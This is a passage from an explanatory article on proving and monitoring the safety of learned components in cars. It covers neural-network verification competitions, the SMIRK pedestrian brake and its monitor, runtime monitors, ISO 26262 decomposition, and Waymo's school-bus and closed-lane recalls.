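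A high share of settled problems doesn't mean the networks are safe. The winner settled 96 percent of the traffic-sign classifier problems, all by finding counterexamples. Those classifiers were trained on the German benchmark that probably underlies Hawkins's stop-sign example.

The solvers can also be wrong. In one set of 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample, one solver wrongly reported proofs for 12 and another for 18. A carmaker that relies on a proof therefore also needs evidence that the solver is reliable. Kaulen and colleagues want solvers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would help because the checker can be much simpler than the solver.

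The most recent round, held in Lisbon in 2026, aimed to compare methods for scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A solver can do well on both even if the properties it verifies have nothing to do with preventing accidents.

### Pixels and pedestrians

The typical image property in these competitions has a simple formula. If *x* is a particular image and *x′* an altered version, then

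$$\max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\tfrac{1}{255}\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\text{class}(x')=\text{class}(x)$$

Every colour value in the image may go up or down by one step out of 255. A CIFAR image has 3,072 such values, so a proof applies to more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, too many to test. But moving the object one pixel to the side usually changes many of the values by more than one step, so the proof doesn't apply to the new image.

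For a car, the property would have to be something like "for every image that contains a pedestrian, the detector reports one". What the detector reports is easy to write as a formula because its output is a set of numbers, but nobody has a formula for whether an image contains a pedestrian. This is the grounding problem that Salay and Czarnecki described, and faster solvers don't help with it. Developers could prove the pixel property for every image in a test set, which would be stronger evidence than testing each image once, but they would still have no proof for a pedestrian who isn't in the set.

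One VNN-COMP problem set avoids this problem by adding a second network, a generator that turns a distance and four other numbers into a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. Solvers can then prove that the estimate stays close to the original distance for a range of inputs, and three solvers settled all 21 problems. This defines "a vehicle at this distance" mathematically, but it relies on a learned component to define what a vehicle looks like. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include a lorry in fog.

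Another set used a small object detector with images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove was that at least one box still identifies the same object after small changes to the image, and the winner proved it for 61 of 72 problems. Object detection is closer to what a car has to do than naming what is in a picture, but these proofs still cover only small changes to individual images.

### The chip, the vehicle and the next version

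A correct proof about a small network can fail to hold in the finished product. One reason is that many solvers model the network with exact real numbers, whereas a chip rounds every result. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the chip can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two chips that add up the same neuron's inputs in a different order can therefore get different results.

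Such differences are usually tiny, but *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows how an attacker can use them to construct images that a network misclassifies despite a proof that it wouldn't. Reluplex has the same weakness. It checks its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result. At VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another.

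*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports that every solver its authors know of has this problem. They believe a practical solution will need strong assumptions about the system on which the network runs. Such assumptions suit a car because its manufacturer chooses the chip and the software. The safety case would have to list these assumptions. Engineers could also avoid floating-point rounding errors by using networks that calculate only with whole numbers. Programmed software that calculates with fractions needs the same care with rounding.

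A bigger gap is that the proofs cover only the network. Katz and colleagues proved that the network gives certain advice for certain inputs, but not that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. To prove that, engineers have to include how each piece of advice changes the aircraft's movement, and how that movement changes the network's next inputs. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a competition for this kind of problem, as a complement to VNN-COMP. CORA, one of the VNN-COMP solvers, can also analyse whether a network controlling a car keeps a safe distance over a period of time. The proof then depends on a model of the car, so worn brakes or a wet road can invalidate it unless the model allows for them.

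Retraining a network invalidates proofs and other evidence about it, so the ACAS Xu developers have to repeat their checks after correcting the error behind requirement 8. This is only a minor problem for networks of this size, because all 186 checks, at 116 seconds each, take no more than six hours. A computer can run them overnight after every change, which is impossible with the lane detector's test drives.

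### Training what engineers could program

Salay and Czarnecki's decision gate requires programmed software wherever that would be acceptable. ACAS Xu already had a lookup table with the right advice for every stored situation, so on a strict reading nobody should have trained the networks. The gate would allow a pedestrian detector but reject the learned components that come closest to meeting the software criteria. A solver can verify those components only against an exact statement of the right answer, and engineers who have one can often write a program instead.

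The developers trained the networks mainly to save memory, since the networks need less than a six-hundredth of the space the table takes up. They also wanted faster answers, so they replaced an earlier single network with 45 small ones. The networks can be more accurate than the table in some situations, because the table holds advice only for separate points, while a network's scores change continuously between them.

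There is a reason for the gate, however. A reviewer can look up any entry in the table, but a network can depart from the table anywhere, as requirement 8 showed. Ten proved requirements specify much less of the network's behavior than the table does. A solver could in principle compare the network with the whole table. If each score takes four bytes, the table's 2 gigabytes hold about 100 million situations. At one second per situation, the comparison would take three years on one processor, or a little more than a day on 1,000.

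Whether the gate excludes ACAS Xu depends on what "acceptable" means. If the table doesn't fit on certified hardware, it isn't an acceptable solution, however easy it is to check. Proofs also make it easier to argue that a learned component is safe, so it would be reasonable to let developers train a network to compute a specifiable function if they can name the limit that the programmed version exceeds and prove that the network meets the requirements.

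The battery estimator is a less clear case. Engineers already have programmed methods that count the charge flowing in and out, convert the voltage of a resting battery into a charge level, or model the cell's chemistry. Temperature, ageing and the rate of discharge complicate all these methods, and networks can learn such relationships from data. But Skoglund and colleagues don't compare their network's accuracy with that of a programmed estimator, so we can't tell whether the network is needed.

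A carmaker could also combine the two. A programmed estimator would provide the main figure, and the network could correct it by at most 3 percentage points. Two lines of code would enforce that limit, and a reviewer could check them as easily as the comparison in the radar software.

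## A pedestrian emergency brake with a runtime monitor

A programmed limit can contain a faulty battery network because the limit and the network's output are both percentages. A network that detects pedestrians is harder to contain because the car has no second figure to compare with its output. SMIRK, an open-source emergency brake, adds a radar, a monitor and programmed rules to such a network. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) includes the system's requirements, test results and complete safety case, so readers can check how well this arrangement works.

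The group came from several Swedish companies and RISE, the institute that produced the battery study. They built SMIRK for a driving simulator and stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

The radar detects an object ahead, and a program calculates how soon the car would hit it if neither changed speed or direction. If the time is less than 4 seconds, a learned component called YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million parameters, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. When it reports one, a monitor checks whether the object resembles the training data. A programmed rule engine then checks the report against common-sense rules, such as that a pedestrian should be on the ground. If the report passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

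The monitor uses a second neural network, an autoencoder, which compresses the part of the image that contains the object to about 3 percent of its size and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder was trained on the detector's training images, it reconstructs similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK doesn't brake.

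The monitor must reject input "that does not resemble the training data", a requirement that gives testers no pass/fail criterion. The developers chose a threshold of 0.004 because it rejected about as many validation images as there were images of foreign objects, though the rejected images were not necessarily the ones showing foreign objects.

The monitor can cancel braking but not start it, a limit that follows from the hazard analysis. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but the driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking, the group's term for sudden braking for something that isn't a pedestrian.

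SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately small, covering single-lane country roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### Results against the limits

Engineers who had not worked on the network tested it on 208,884 new images.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
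| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False reports per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sets of five successive images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network had to locate any pedestrian within 80 metres to an accuracy of 50 centimetres. The median error was 1.0 centimetre and the largest was 12.8 centimetres. The network also had to process at least 10 images per second, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds.

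Under the fourth requirement, 99 percent of the sets must contain no more than one miss, so at most 1 percent may fail. With the network and the monitor together, 2.3 percent failed. Borg and colleagues conclude that this combination meets every requirement, but SMIRK passes the fourth only because the test used a limit of 3 percent. The network alone would have met either limit, but it exceeded the limit on false reports. The developers had set its confidence threshold to give a false-report rate of 0.1 percent on their own data, and the rate doubled on new images.

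The figure for identified pedestrians is a percentage of all images within the 80 metres, including the 3.7 percent that show no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3 percent. If the testers had raised the share of images without a pedestrian to 10 percent, a perfect detector would have failed the requirement. With the monitor on, SMIRK identified the pedestrian in 98.0 percent of the images that show one. A reviewer could fix this by having the requirement say "of all images that show a pedestrian".

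The limit on false reports has a similar problem. Apart from people, the only objects in the test were cubes and pyramids, which appeared in 1,000 images. The published tables imply that the network alone made 456 false reports on those images. The overall rate stays low because only about one image in 200 shows such an object. With a tenth as many cubes and pyramids, the network would have met the limit without a monitor. An assessor therefore learns little from a per-image limit unless the requirement also fixes what share of images contain something that could fool the network.

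The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid. The remaining false positives were bounding boxes that fitted real pedestrians poorly, so braking would still have been correct.

### The road worker

That success had a price, which becomes visible when the misses are sorted by group.

| Group | Images | Missed by network alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
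| Child | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Road worker | 67,609 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Anyone 50 to 80 m away | 65,330 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Anyone at the edge of the picture | 1,031 | 16% | 22% |

The group calls children the most troublesome subgroup, but nearly all of SMIRK's failures to detect them happened beyond 80 metres, where the requirements don't apply. Within 80 metres, SMIRK missed the child in 0.6 percent of images.

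The monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car, and 92 percent of them involved the road worker. The three people in the test walked through the same 616 scenarios, so each appears in about 29,000 images within that range. SMIRK therefore missed the road worker in about 9 percent of those images, which is above the 7 percent limit. The overall miss rate of 3.2 percent is within the limit because SMIRK missed the woman and the child less often.

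The likely reason is that the training images showed two men and a woman in ordinary clothes and nobody dressed for roadworks. The monitor met its requirement, since a road worker doesn't resemble the training data. It can't tell an unfamiliar pedestrian from an unfamiliar object. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also treats that object as unfamiliar from then on, so a single bad frame can prevent emergency braking for a person.

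One robustness requirement is that the component must identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", but it sets no numerical limit. If the 7 percent limit had applied to each type of pedestrian separately, the component would clearly have failed, and the developers could then have added road workers to the training data.

The monitor also doesn't cover anything less than 10 metres away. The team switched it off at that range because, during development, it couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians at close range. They attribute the problem to the training data, in which most pedestrians were further away.

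### What the simulation supports

The group also tested the whole system in the simulator. From 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, they chose 25 pedestrian scenarios that together include every pair of conditions, and they added 13 scenarios with simple shapes. They then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10 percent. SMIRK never braked for a shape, and in all 25 pedestrian scenarios it decided to brake at the first opportunity.

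The car still hit the pedestrian in two tests. In one, the person started only 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the person started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. The impact came about a second later, and a car braking hard should lose roughly 8 metres per second in that time. The results show no delay in the decision to brake, so the cause probably lies between that decision and the wheels. Both tests count as passes because SMIRK only has to begin braking to meet the safety requirement.

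Borg and colleagues say they show how to provide sufficient evidence that the learned component is safe within its narrow domain. They don't claim it would be safe on a real road. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenes hardly vary, and they contain only what someone has added. All pedestrians share one radar signature and all shapes share another, so the tests provide little evidence of how a real radar would perform. The group also found in earlier work that very similar tests can give considerably different results in two simulators.

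They expect the requirements to carry over to real vehicles, but think the work on data and deployment would change most. The data would certainly need to include more people, since the 202,712 pedestrian images in the final test show only three different people.

### Putting the requirement on a checker

SMIRK sets numerical limits on its learned component. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes a different approach, in which designers accept that the component will make mistakes and place the verifiable requirement on a programmed checker beside it. The checker monitors the learned component's output or the car's reaction, and stops the function or substitutes a safe value when it detects danger. If the two are sufficiently independent, the learned component no longer counts as safety-related, and the checker takes over the component's full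 integrity level.

ISO 26262 has its own version, called ASIL decomposition, which *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* places in Part 9, Clause 5. Engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, which may each have a lower ASIL. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
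| ASIL D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A, or C and QM |
| ASIL B | A and A, or B and QM |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

The splits with QM (ordinary quality management) are the attractive ones for learned components, because a programmed checker could meet ASIL D with conventional methods while the network beside it had no ASIL.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) requires each of the two elements to be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself and to be sufficiently independent of the other. A checker that only reviews the network's outputs usually fails the first condition. SMIRK's monitor, for example, can prevent ghost braking by itself, but it can't brake for a pedestrian the network missed.

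How the car combines the two outputs also matters. Suppose two independent detectors each miss 1 percent of pedestrians and raise a false alarm in 0.1 percent of images.

| Rule | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Brake only if both report a pedestrian | 2% | 0.0001% |
| Brake if either reports a pedestrian | 0.01% | 0.2% |

Either rule makes one hazard much rarer and roughly doubles the other. SMIRK follows the first rule, which makes sense while a driver is there to brake when the system misses a pedestrian. A robotaxi has no driver, so its checker should be able to start braking, and its developers then have to deal with more false alarms. The figures also assume that the two detectors' errors are independent, which is as doubtful when both face the same low sun as it was for the lane detector's successive frames.

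### Monitors generated from formal rules

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present a recent form of the idea called FAME. Engineers write safety rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for values that change over time, and a tool turns each rule into a small program that checks the network while the car drives. One of their examples is

$$G\big((\text{dist}<30\;\wedge\;\text{is\_ped})\;\Rightarrow\;F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{conf}>0.8)\big)$$

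*G* means "always" and *F* means "at some point in the given interval". Whenever an object classified as a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the network's confidence must exceed 0.8 at some point within the next 0.1 seconds. The requirement is precise enough for any tester, and the program that checks it is short enough to review.

The test used a stricter rule, which required the confidence to stay above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames while the pedestrian was within a 30-metre cone ahead of the car. The network was YOLOv4, an older detector from the same family as SMIRK's, running in the CARLA driving simulator. The monitor used less than 0.1 percent of the network's computing time. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures, or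 93.5 percent.

The experiment defined a failure as an output that broke the rule, so that percentage mostly confirms that the generated program evaluates the rule correctly. In one of the 29 cases, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian on the pavement. The network never lost the person, but its confidence fell to 0.6 for three frames. The rule's wording also omits the number of frames over which the 90 percent is calculated. Three bad frames break the rule over a window of 29 frames but not over one of 30.

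In the two cases the monitor missed, the network had classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor's rule applies only to objects that the network classifies as pedestrians, so a network that never detected a pedestrian would always satisfy it. Such a network would also satisfy the Waterloo audit's rule on height. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that if an object is truly a pedestrian, the network must not classify it as a statue. A program can check this in a simulator, where the true class of every object is available. On the road, the program would first have to determine whether the object is truly a pedestrian, which is the same task the network is meant to perform.

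The monitor did better when glare blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds. The network lost a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised the alarm because a person it had been tracking nearby disappeared without leaving the area. This check works without a model of what a person looks like. But it can't raise the alarm for a pedestrian who first steps into the road during the glare, because the monitor has no earlier track of that person.

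The samples are also small. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 percent of runs, or about two false alarms per hour of driving if each run lasted a minute. By the same calculation, the 29 catches out of 31 mean the true detection rate could be as low as 79 percent.

One proposal is to use the FAME monitor for ASIL decomposition, pairing a learned component responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to ASIL B. Under the permitted splits, the network would still have to meet ASIL B. The monitor also depends on the network's labels and confidence scores, so it is not independent of the network and cannot brake for a pedestrian by itself. FAME is still useful as a diagnostic because it detects some failures that would otherwise go unnoticed and raises an alarm that the rest of the car can act on.

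It is also difficult to decide what the car should do after an alarm. *On the Application of ISO 26262* points out that the standard tacitly assumes a vehicle is safe once a faulty function is switched off. That isn't true of a car that drives itself. FAME allows an emergency stop, a switch to a backup or a change to more cautious driving. If every alarm triggered an emergency stop, the car would have stopped in 29 of the 100 difficult runs, once because of a mailbox. Slowing down is milder, but doing it whenever it rains will annoy passengers and the drivers behind them.

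### Checkers in production cars

The Mercedes-Benz CLA runs NVIDIA software that pairs an end-to-end learned driving system with a "parallel classical safety stack", according to Kani in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. The safety organisation Euro NCAP gave the CLA its highest overall score of 2025. NVIDIA planned to bring the car's address-to-address driving assistance, which the driver still has to supervise, to American roads by the end of 2026.

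NVIDIA says the classical layer adds redundancy and keeps the car within defined safety limits, but it doesn't publish those limits, the layer's ASIL or how often the layer overrules the learned driver. Kani reports that NVIDIA's operating system conforms to ASIL D, but the operating system is programmed software that runs underneath both layers. A Euro NCAP score measures the whole car's performance, so it can't show which layer prevented a collision. The CLA is therefore evidence that carmakers can put such a design on the market, but not yet that the classical layer would catch the learned driver's mistakes.

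Two robotaxi companies also use checkers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer in the car that verifies the paths its learned model generates. But Waymo's underlying model also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the checking layer relies on those signals, a pedestrian the model fails to detect could be missing from both the plan and the check.

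Zoox (2026) goes further and gives its collision checker its own perception and algorithms. The checker can veto the main system's planned path (The Next Web, 2026). According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Software Engineer* (2026), the checker's perception combines geometric algorithms with deep learning, so part of the checker is also learned.

Zoox applies the ISO 26262 process to the vehicle platform, including the sensors, computers and firmware. It uses simulation, closed-course tests and road data to evaluate the driving software, which includes the collision checker. The checker may well make the car much safer, but its learned part needs the same kind of statistical evidence as the system it checks.

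### Asking whether anything is there

Engineers can avoid much of this by giving the checker an easier question. A programmed component doesn't have to know what a pedestrian is to notice that something solid is in the way. If *d* is the distance to the nearest object in the car's path, *v* the car's speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its braking deceleration, the checker has to brake when

$$d\;\le\;v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

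At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the limit is about 15 metres. Testers can check this comparison as thoroughly as the one in the radar code, and check the distance with a tape measure.

Drifting plastic bags were a problem for the Waterloo audit's rule "avoid all obstacles". They are less of a problem for a checker that acts only about one second before a possible collision, because by then the learned component has usually slowed the car or the bag has blown away. SMIRK evaluates its camera input earlier, 4 seconds before the possible collision, when the car is still 56 metres away at this speed.

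Waiting leaves some pedestrians unprotected, though. In that last second a pedestrian can walk about 1.5 metres, so someone standing a metre outside the car's path can step into it when it is too late to stop. To protect that person, the car must slow down earlier, either when it recognises a pedestrian or near everything at the roadside. The checker therefore takes over only part of the original requirement. The learned component must still meet the rest, at the ASIL assigned to that requirement.

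Using different sensors makes the independence argument easier. Low sun that blinds a camera doesn't affect a radar, and a radar has no training data from which road workers could be missing. But a camera and a radar may still share a power supply or a computer, and heavy rain can impair several kinds of sensor at once. *Safety design concepts* asks engineers to analyse both what could disable the component and its monitor together and how a failure of one could spread to the other. Engineers already do this for conventional systems. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites work that also verifies independence and diversity while the system is running.

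The checker can cause ghost braking too, so its false alarms need a limit. Suppose the limit is one needless emergency stop in 10,000 hours. Under the zero-failure rule used for the lane detector, it takes about 30,000 hours of driving without a needless stop to show this with 95 percent confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night could cover that in under two weeks. Engineers could replay the recorded sensor data after every change to the checker's code.

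## Robotaxis that must stop for school buses

A checker that only measures the distance to the nearest obstacle would let a car drive past a stopped school bus, because the lane beside the bus is usually clear. But Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped when they approach a school bus that has halted with its red lights flashing, since a child may be about to cross. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke this rule in Austin during the 2025–26 school year.

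The rule that robotaxis must stop for school buses is a better safety requirement than most written for learned components. Its link to the hazard is obvious, and violations are easy to identify when a bus has cameras on its stop arms, the signs that swing out from its side, because they record every car that passes. It is difficult to show before a release that the car will obey the rule at every bus it meets.

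### How an update made stopped cars drive on

Waymo explained the fault in a filing to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have a feature to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car yielding to a school bus as an obstruction and made it drive on to clear the road. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued while the stop arm was still out.

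Part of this fault is an ordinary conflict between two requirements. The car must make way for a school bus but also remain stationary for one, and nothing specified which requirement took priority. ISO 26262 requires consistency to prevent such conflicts, and a reviewer could have found this one on paper without knowing anything about neural networks. The correction, also ordinary, stopped the software from ranking "don't impede" above "remain stationary".

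The timing was harder to foresee, because the feature had been in the cars before without causing this behaviour and became dangerous when Waymo changed the predictions it relied on. Software engineers call this a regression, a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work. The usual defence is to repeat old tests on every new version. The filing doesn't mention any school-bus tests of the August release. A test that only checked whether the car stops for the bus would have counted many of the faulty encounters as successes, because the car did stop before it drove on.

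### Violations after the fix

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes earlier incidents of the same kind as likely, given that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. Waymo's engineers found the fault the same month. On 30 October a company committee decided to correct it outside the normal release schedule, and the new software reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". The filing gives no details of that validation, such as how many encounters with buses it included.

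Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the school district's letter to Waymo of 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one of them, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five came after Waymo told the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of the cars may still have had the old software, since the rollout only began that day, so those five violations don't prove that the correction failed.

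The later violations are stronger evidence because at least seven came after the fleet had received the correction. The district issued its 20th citation on 1 December, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, matching the total of 24 that the district confirmed in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Another report, on 14 January, involved a bus on a special-needs route. Federal investigators later looked into a 25 March case, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

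The recall filing suggests why. Waymo traced only 12 citations to the fault it had found, but the district had already counted 19 violations, so at least seven had another cause or one that Waymo had not identified. The November software included other improvements around school buses, but fixing the known fault could not be expected to prevent violations with other causes.

It's hard to tell from these dates whether the update helped. Between 17 November and 14 January, about eight weeks, the district recorded six violations. If three of those weeks were school holidays, the old rate would have produced about eight violations, and the difference between six and eight could easily be due to chance. Waymo may also have been driving more in Austin by then. A useful comparison needs the number of times its cars encountered a stopped bus, which isn't in any of these documents.

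The record after March looks much better. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since then. Late March to early November includes about 20 school weeks, and the old Austin rate would have led to about 30 violations in that time. By the zero-failure rule, 20 weeks without a violation would put the rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate. Something evidently changed, though the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a count of encounters that went well.

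NHTSA nevertheless opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and the agency found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

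### The car that asked for help

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, reconstructed the 12 January violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In clear weather, an empty Waymo approached the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

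The car might have met a requirement on its detector in this case, since it stopped and identified a possible school bus. The violation happened because the car was uncertain and the remote assistant made a mistake. A safety requirement for the vehicle and the tests for it therefore have to cover the remote assistant too. Engineers could also require a car that can't tell whether a bus has its signals on to wait until a second assistant confirms that they are off. That rule would be easy to program and check, but it would sometimes leave a robotaxi waiting behind an empty parked bus.

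Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this before deciding on the recall, and the company believed its update made the cars better than human drivers in such situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo may well have been right about that and still have broken the law, because the Texas code requires drivers to stop for every school bus with its lights flashing, not just to pass fewer of them than other drivers do.

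The district pointed out that about 98 percent of the people cited in the first semester didn't get a second citation, whereas Waymo had received two dozen. This comparison is unfair to Waymo if it treats the whole fleet as one driver, because any single person meets far fewer buses. But unlike human drivers, the cars all run the same software, so every car has the same fault until the company corrects it, which is what ISO 26262 means by a systematic fault.

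The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the problem was solved. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused. If Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, that is an argument for keeping them on the road in those hours, since many of their passengers would otherwise have travelled in cars driven by people. It's a weaker argument for driving on the same streets as school buses, because the cars could have avoided those streets.

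### Closed lanes on the freeway

A similar sequence of faults and fixes occurred on freeways in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. The company restricted freeway driving, introduced what it called operational mitigations, and then lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo stopped freeway rides again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and began resuming the rides on 25 June with new software.

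According to the filing, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" didn't recognise the roadworks. The two causes call for different evidence. Engineers can write down an order of priorities and review it, as they could have for the school buses. Recognising roadworks is a perception task that can't be completely specified, because a closure may consist of cones, barrels, an arrow board or a parked lorry. Since the filing says "and/or", an outsider can't tell how many cases each cause explains, or which requirement failed.

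The June software improved both. It also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, which is sensible because it reduces harm even when the cars recognize the zone late. But eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and a few days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

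| Software change | Evidence before release, as far as the public record goes | What the road then showed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of other road users, August 2025 | None described for school buses | 12 citations traced to the change |
| School-bus correction, November 2025 | "Successful validation", no details | At least seven more violations in Austin by late March |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | Causes identified, no test results | Eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
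| Closed lanes, 6 November 2026 | None described | Three more incidents on 9 November |

Waymo certainly tested these releases, and its internal records may contain good reasons for trusting them. The table shows only that an outsider cannot match any of the releases to a stated requirement and a result. It also omits the releases that caused no trouble, presumably the majority.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried the next day to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. The department called the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly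 entered places where people were working. Waymo, which reported no injuries or collisions, also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other cities.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. The recall for closed freeway lanes still had no software remedy at the end of the month, so Waymo kept the cars off freeways. That meets the requirement completely but gives up freeway driving. It is the clearest example here of narrowing the operational design domain when nobody can show that a component works in all of it.

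The other recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision that happened after a car followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished that update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The requirement has to specify how long an instruction remains valid after the person who gave it is out of view, just as it would specify how old a radar message can be before the software ignores it. It is easy to test whether the software applies this time limit, but harder to test whether it interpreted the gesture correctly.

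### Where the requirement goes in an end-to-end system

Waymo could describe its school-bus fault in a paragraph because its software has parts with recognisable functions, including one that predicts what others will do. In a fully modular design, one component detects the bus and its signals, another predicts how traffic will move, and a third plans a path. Engineers can split the Texas rule between the detector and the planner. The detector must report the extended stop arm, which is as hard to specify as any perception task. The planner must keep the speed at zero while the detector reports the arm as extended, which takes a few lines of code.

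End-to-end driving removes the boundaries between components by using a single network to turn sensor data into a planned path, typically a series of positions for the next few seconds. Developers train the network mostly on recordings of human driving and adjust all of its parameters together, so an error in the path can change how the network processes the image. If human drivers in the recordings stop for school buses, the network may learn to do so without producing an output that means "school bus", in which case there is no bus detector for a requirement to apply to. The recordings may also include drivers who failed to stop, like the five in Austin.

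An end-to-end network can use everything in the image, and it improves with more data without anyone writing new rules. A modular system passes on only what its engineers thought to include, so its planner might receive "pedestrian, 20 metres" without the information that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. Errors also accumulate when each component processes the previous one's output as if it were correct.

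The Waterloo audits advised against this approach in 2017, but several companies have since adopted it. Tesla moved its driver assistance for city streets to an end-to-end network in 2024, and the British company Wayve has built its business on one. NVIDIA's software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs such a network with a rule-based safety layer. Waymo's design lies in between. Its 2025 account describes a large learned model whose parts the company trains together, but which also produces explicit objects and road features. It also describes a separate layer that checks the resulting path. The message to the remote assistant in January fits this description, since the software could hardly send a question about a school bus with active signals unless some part of it represented one.

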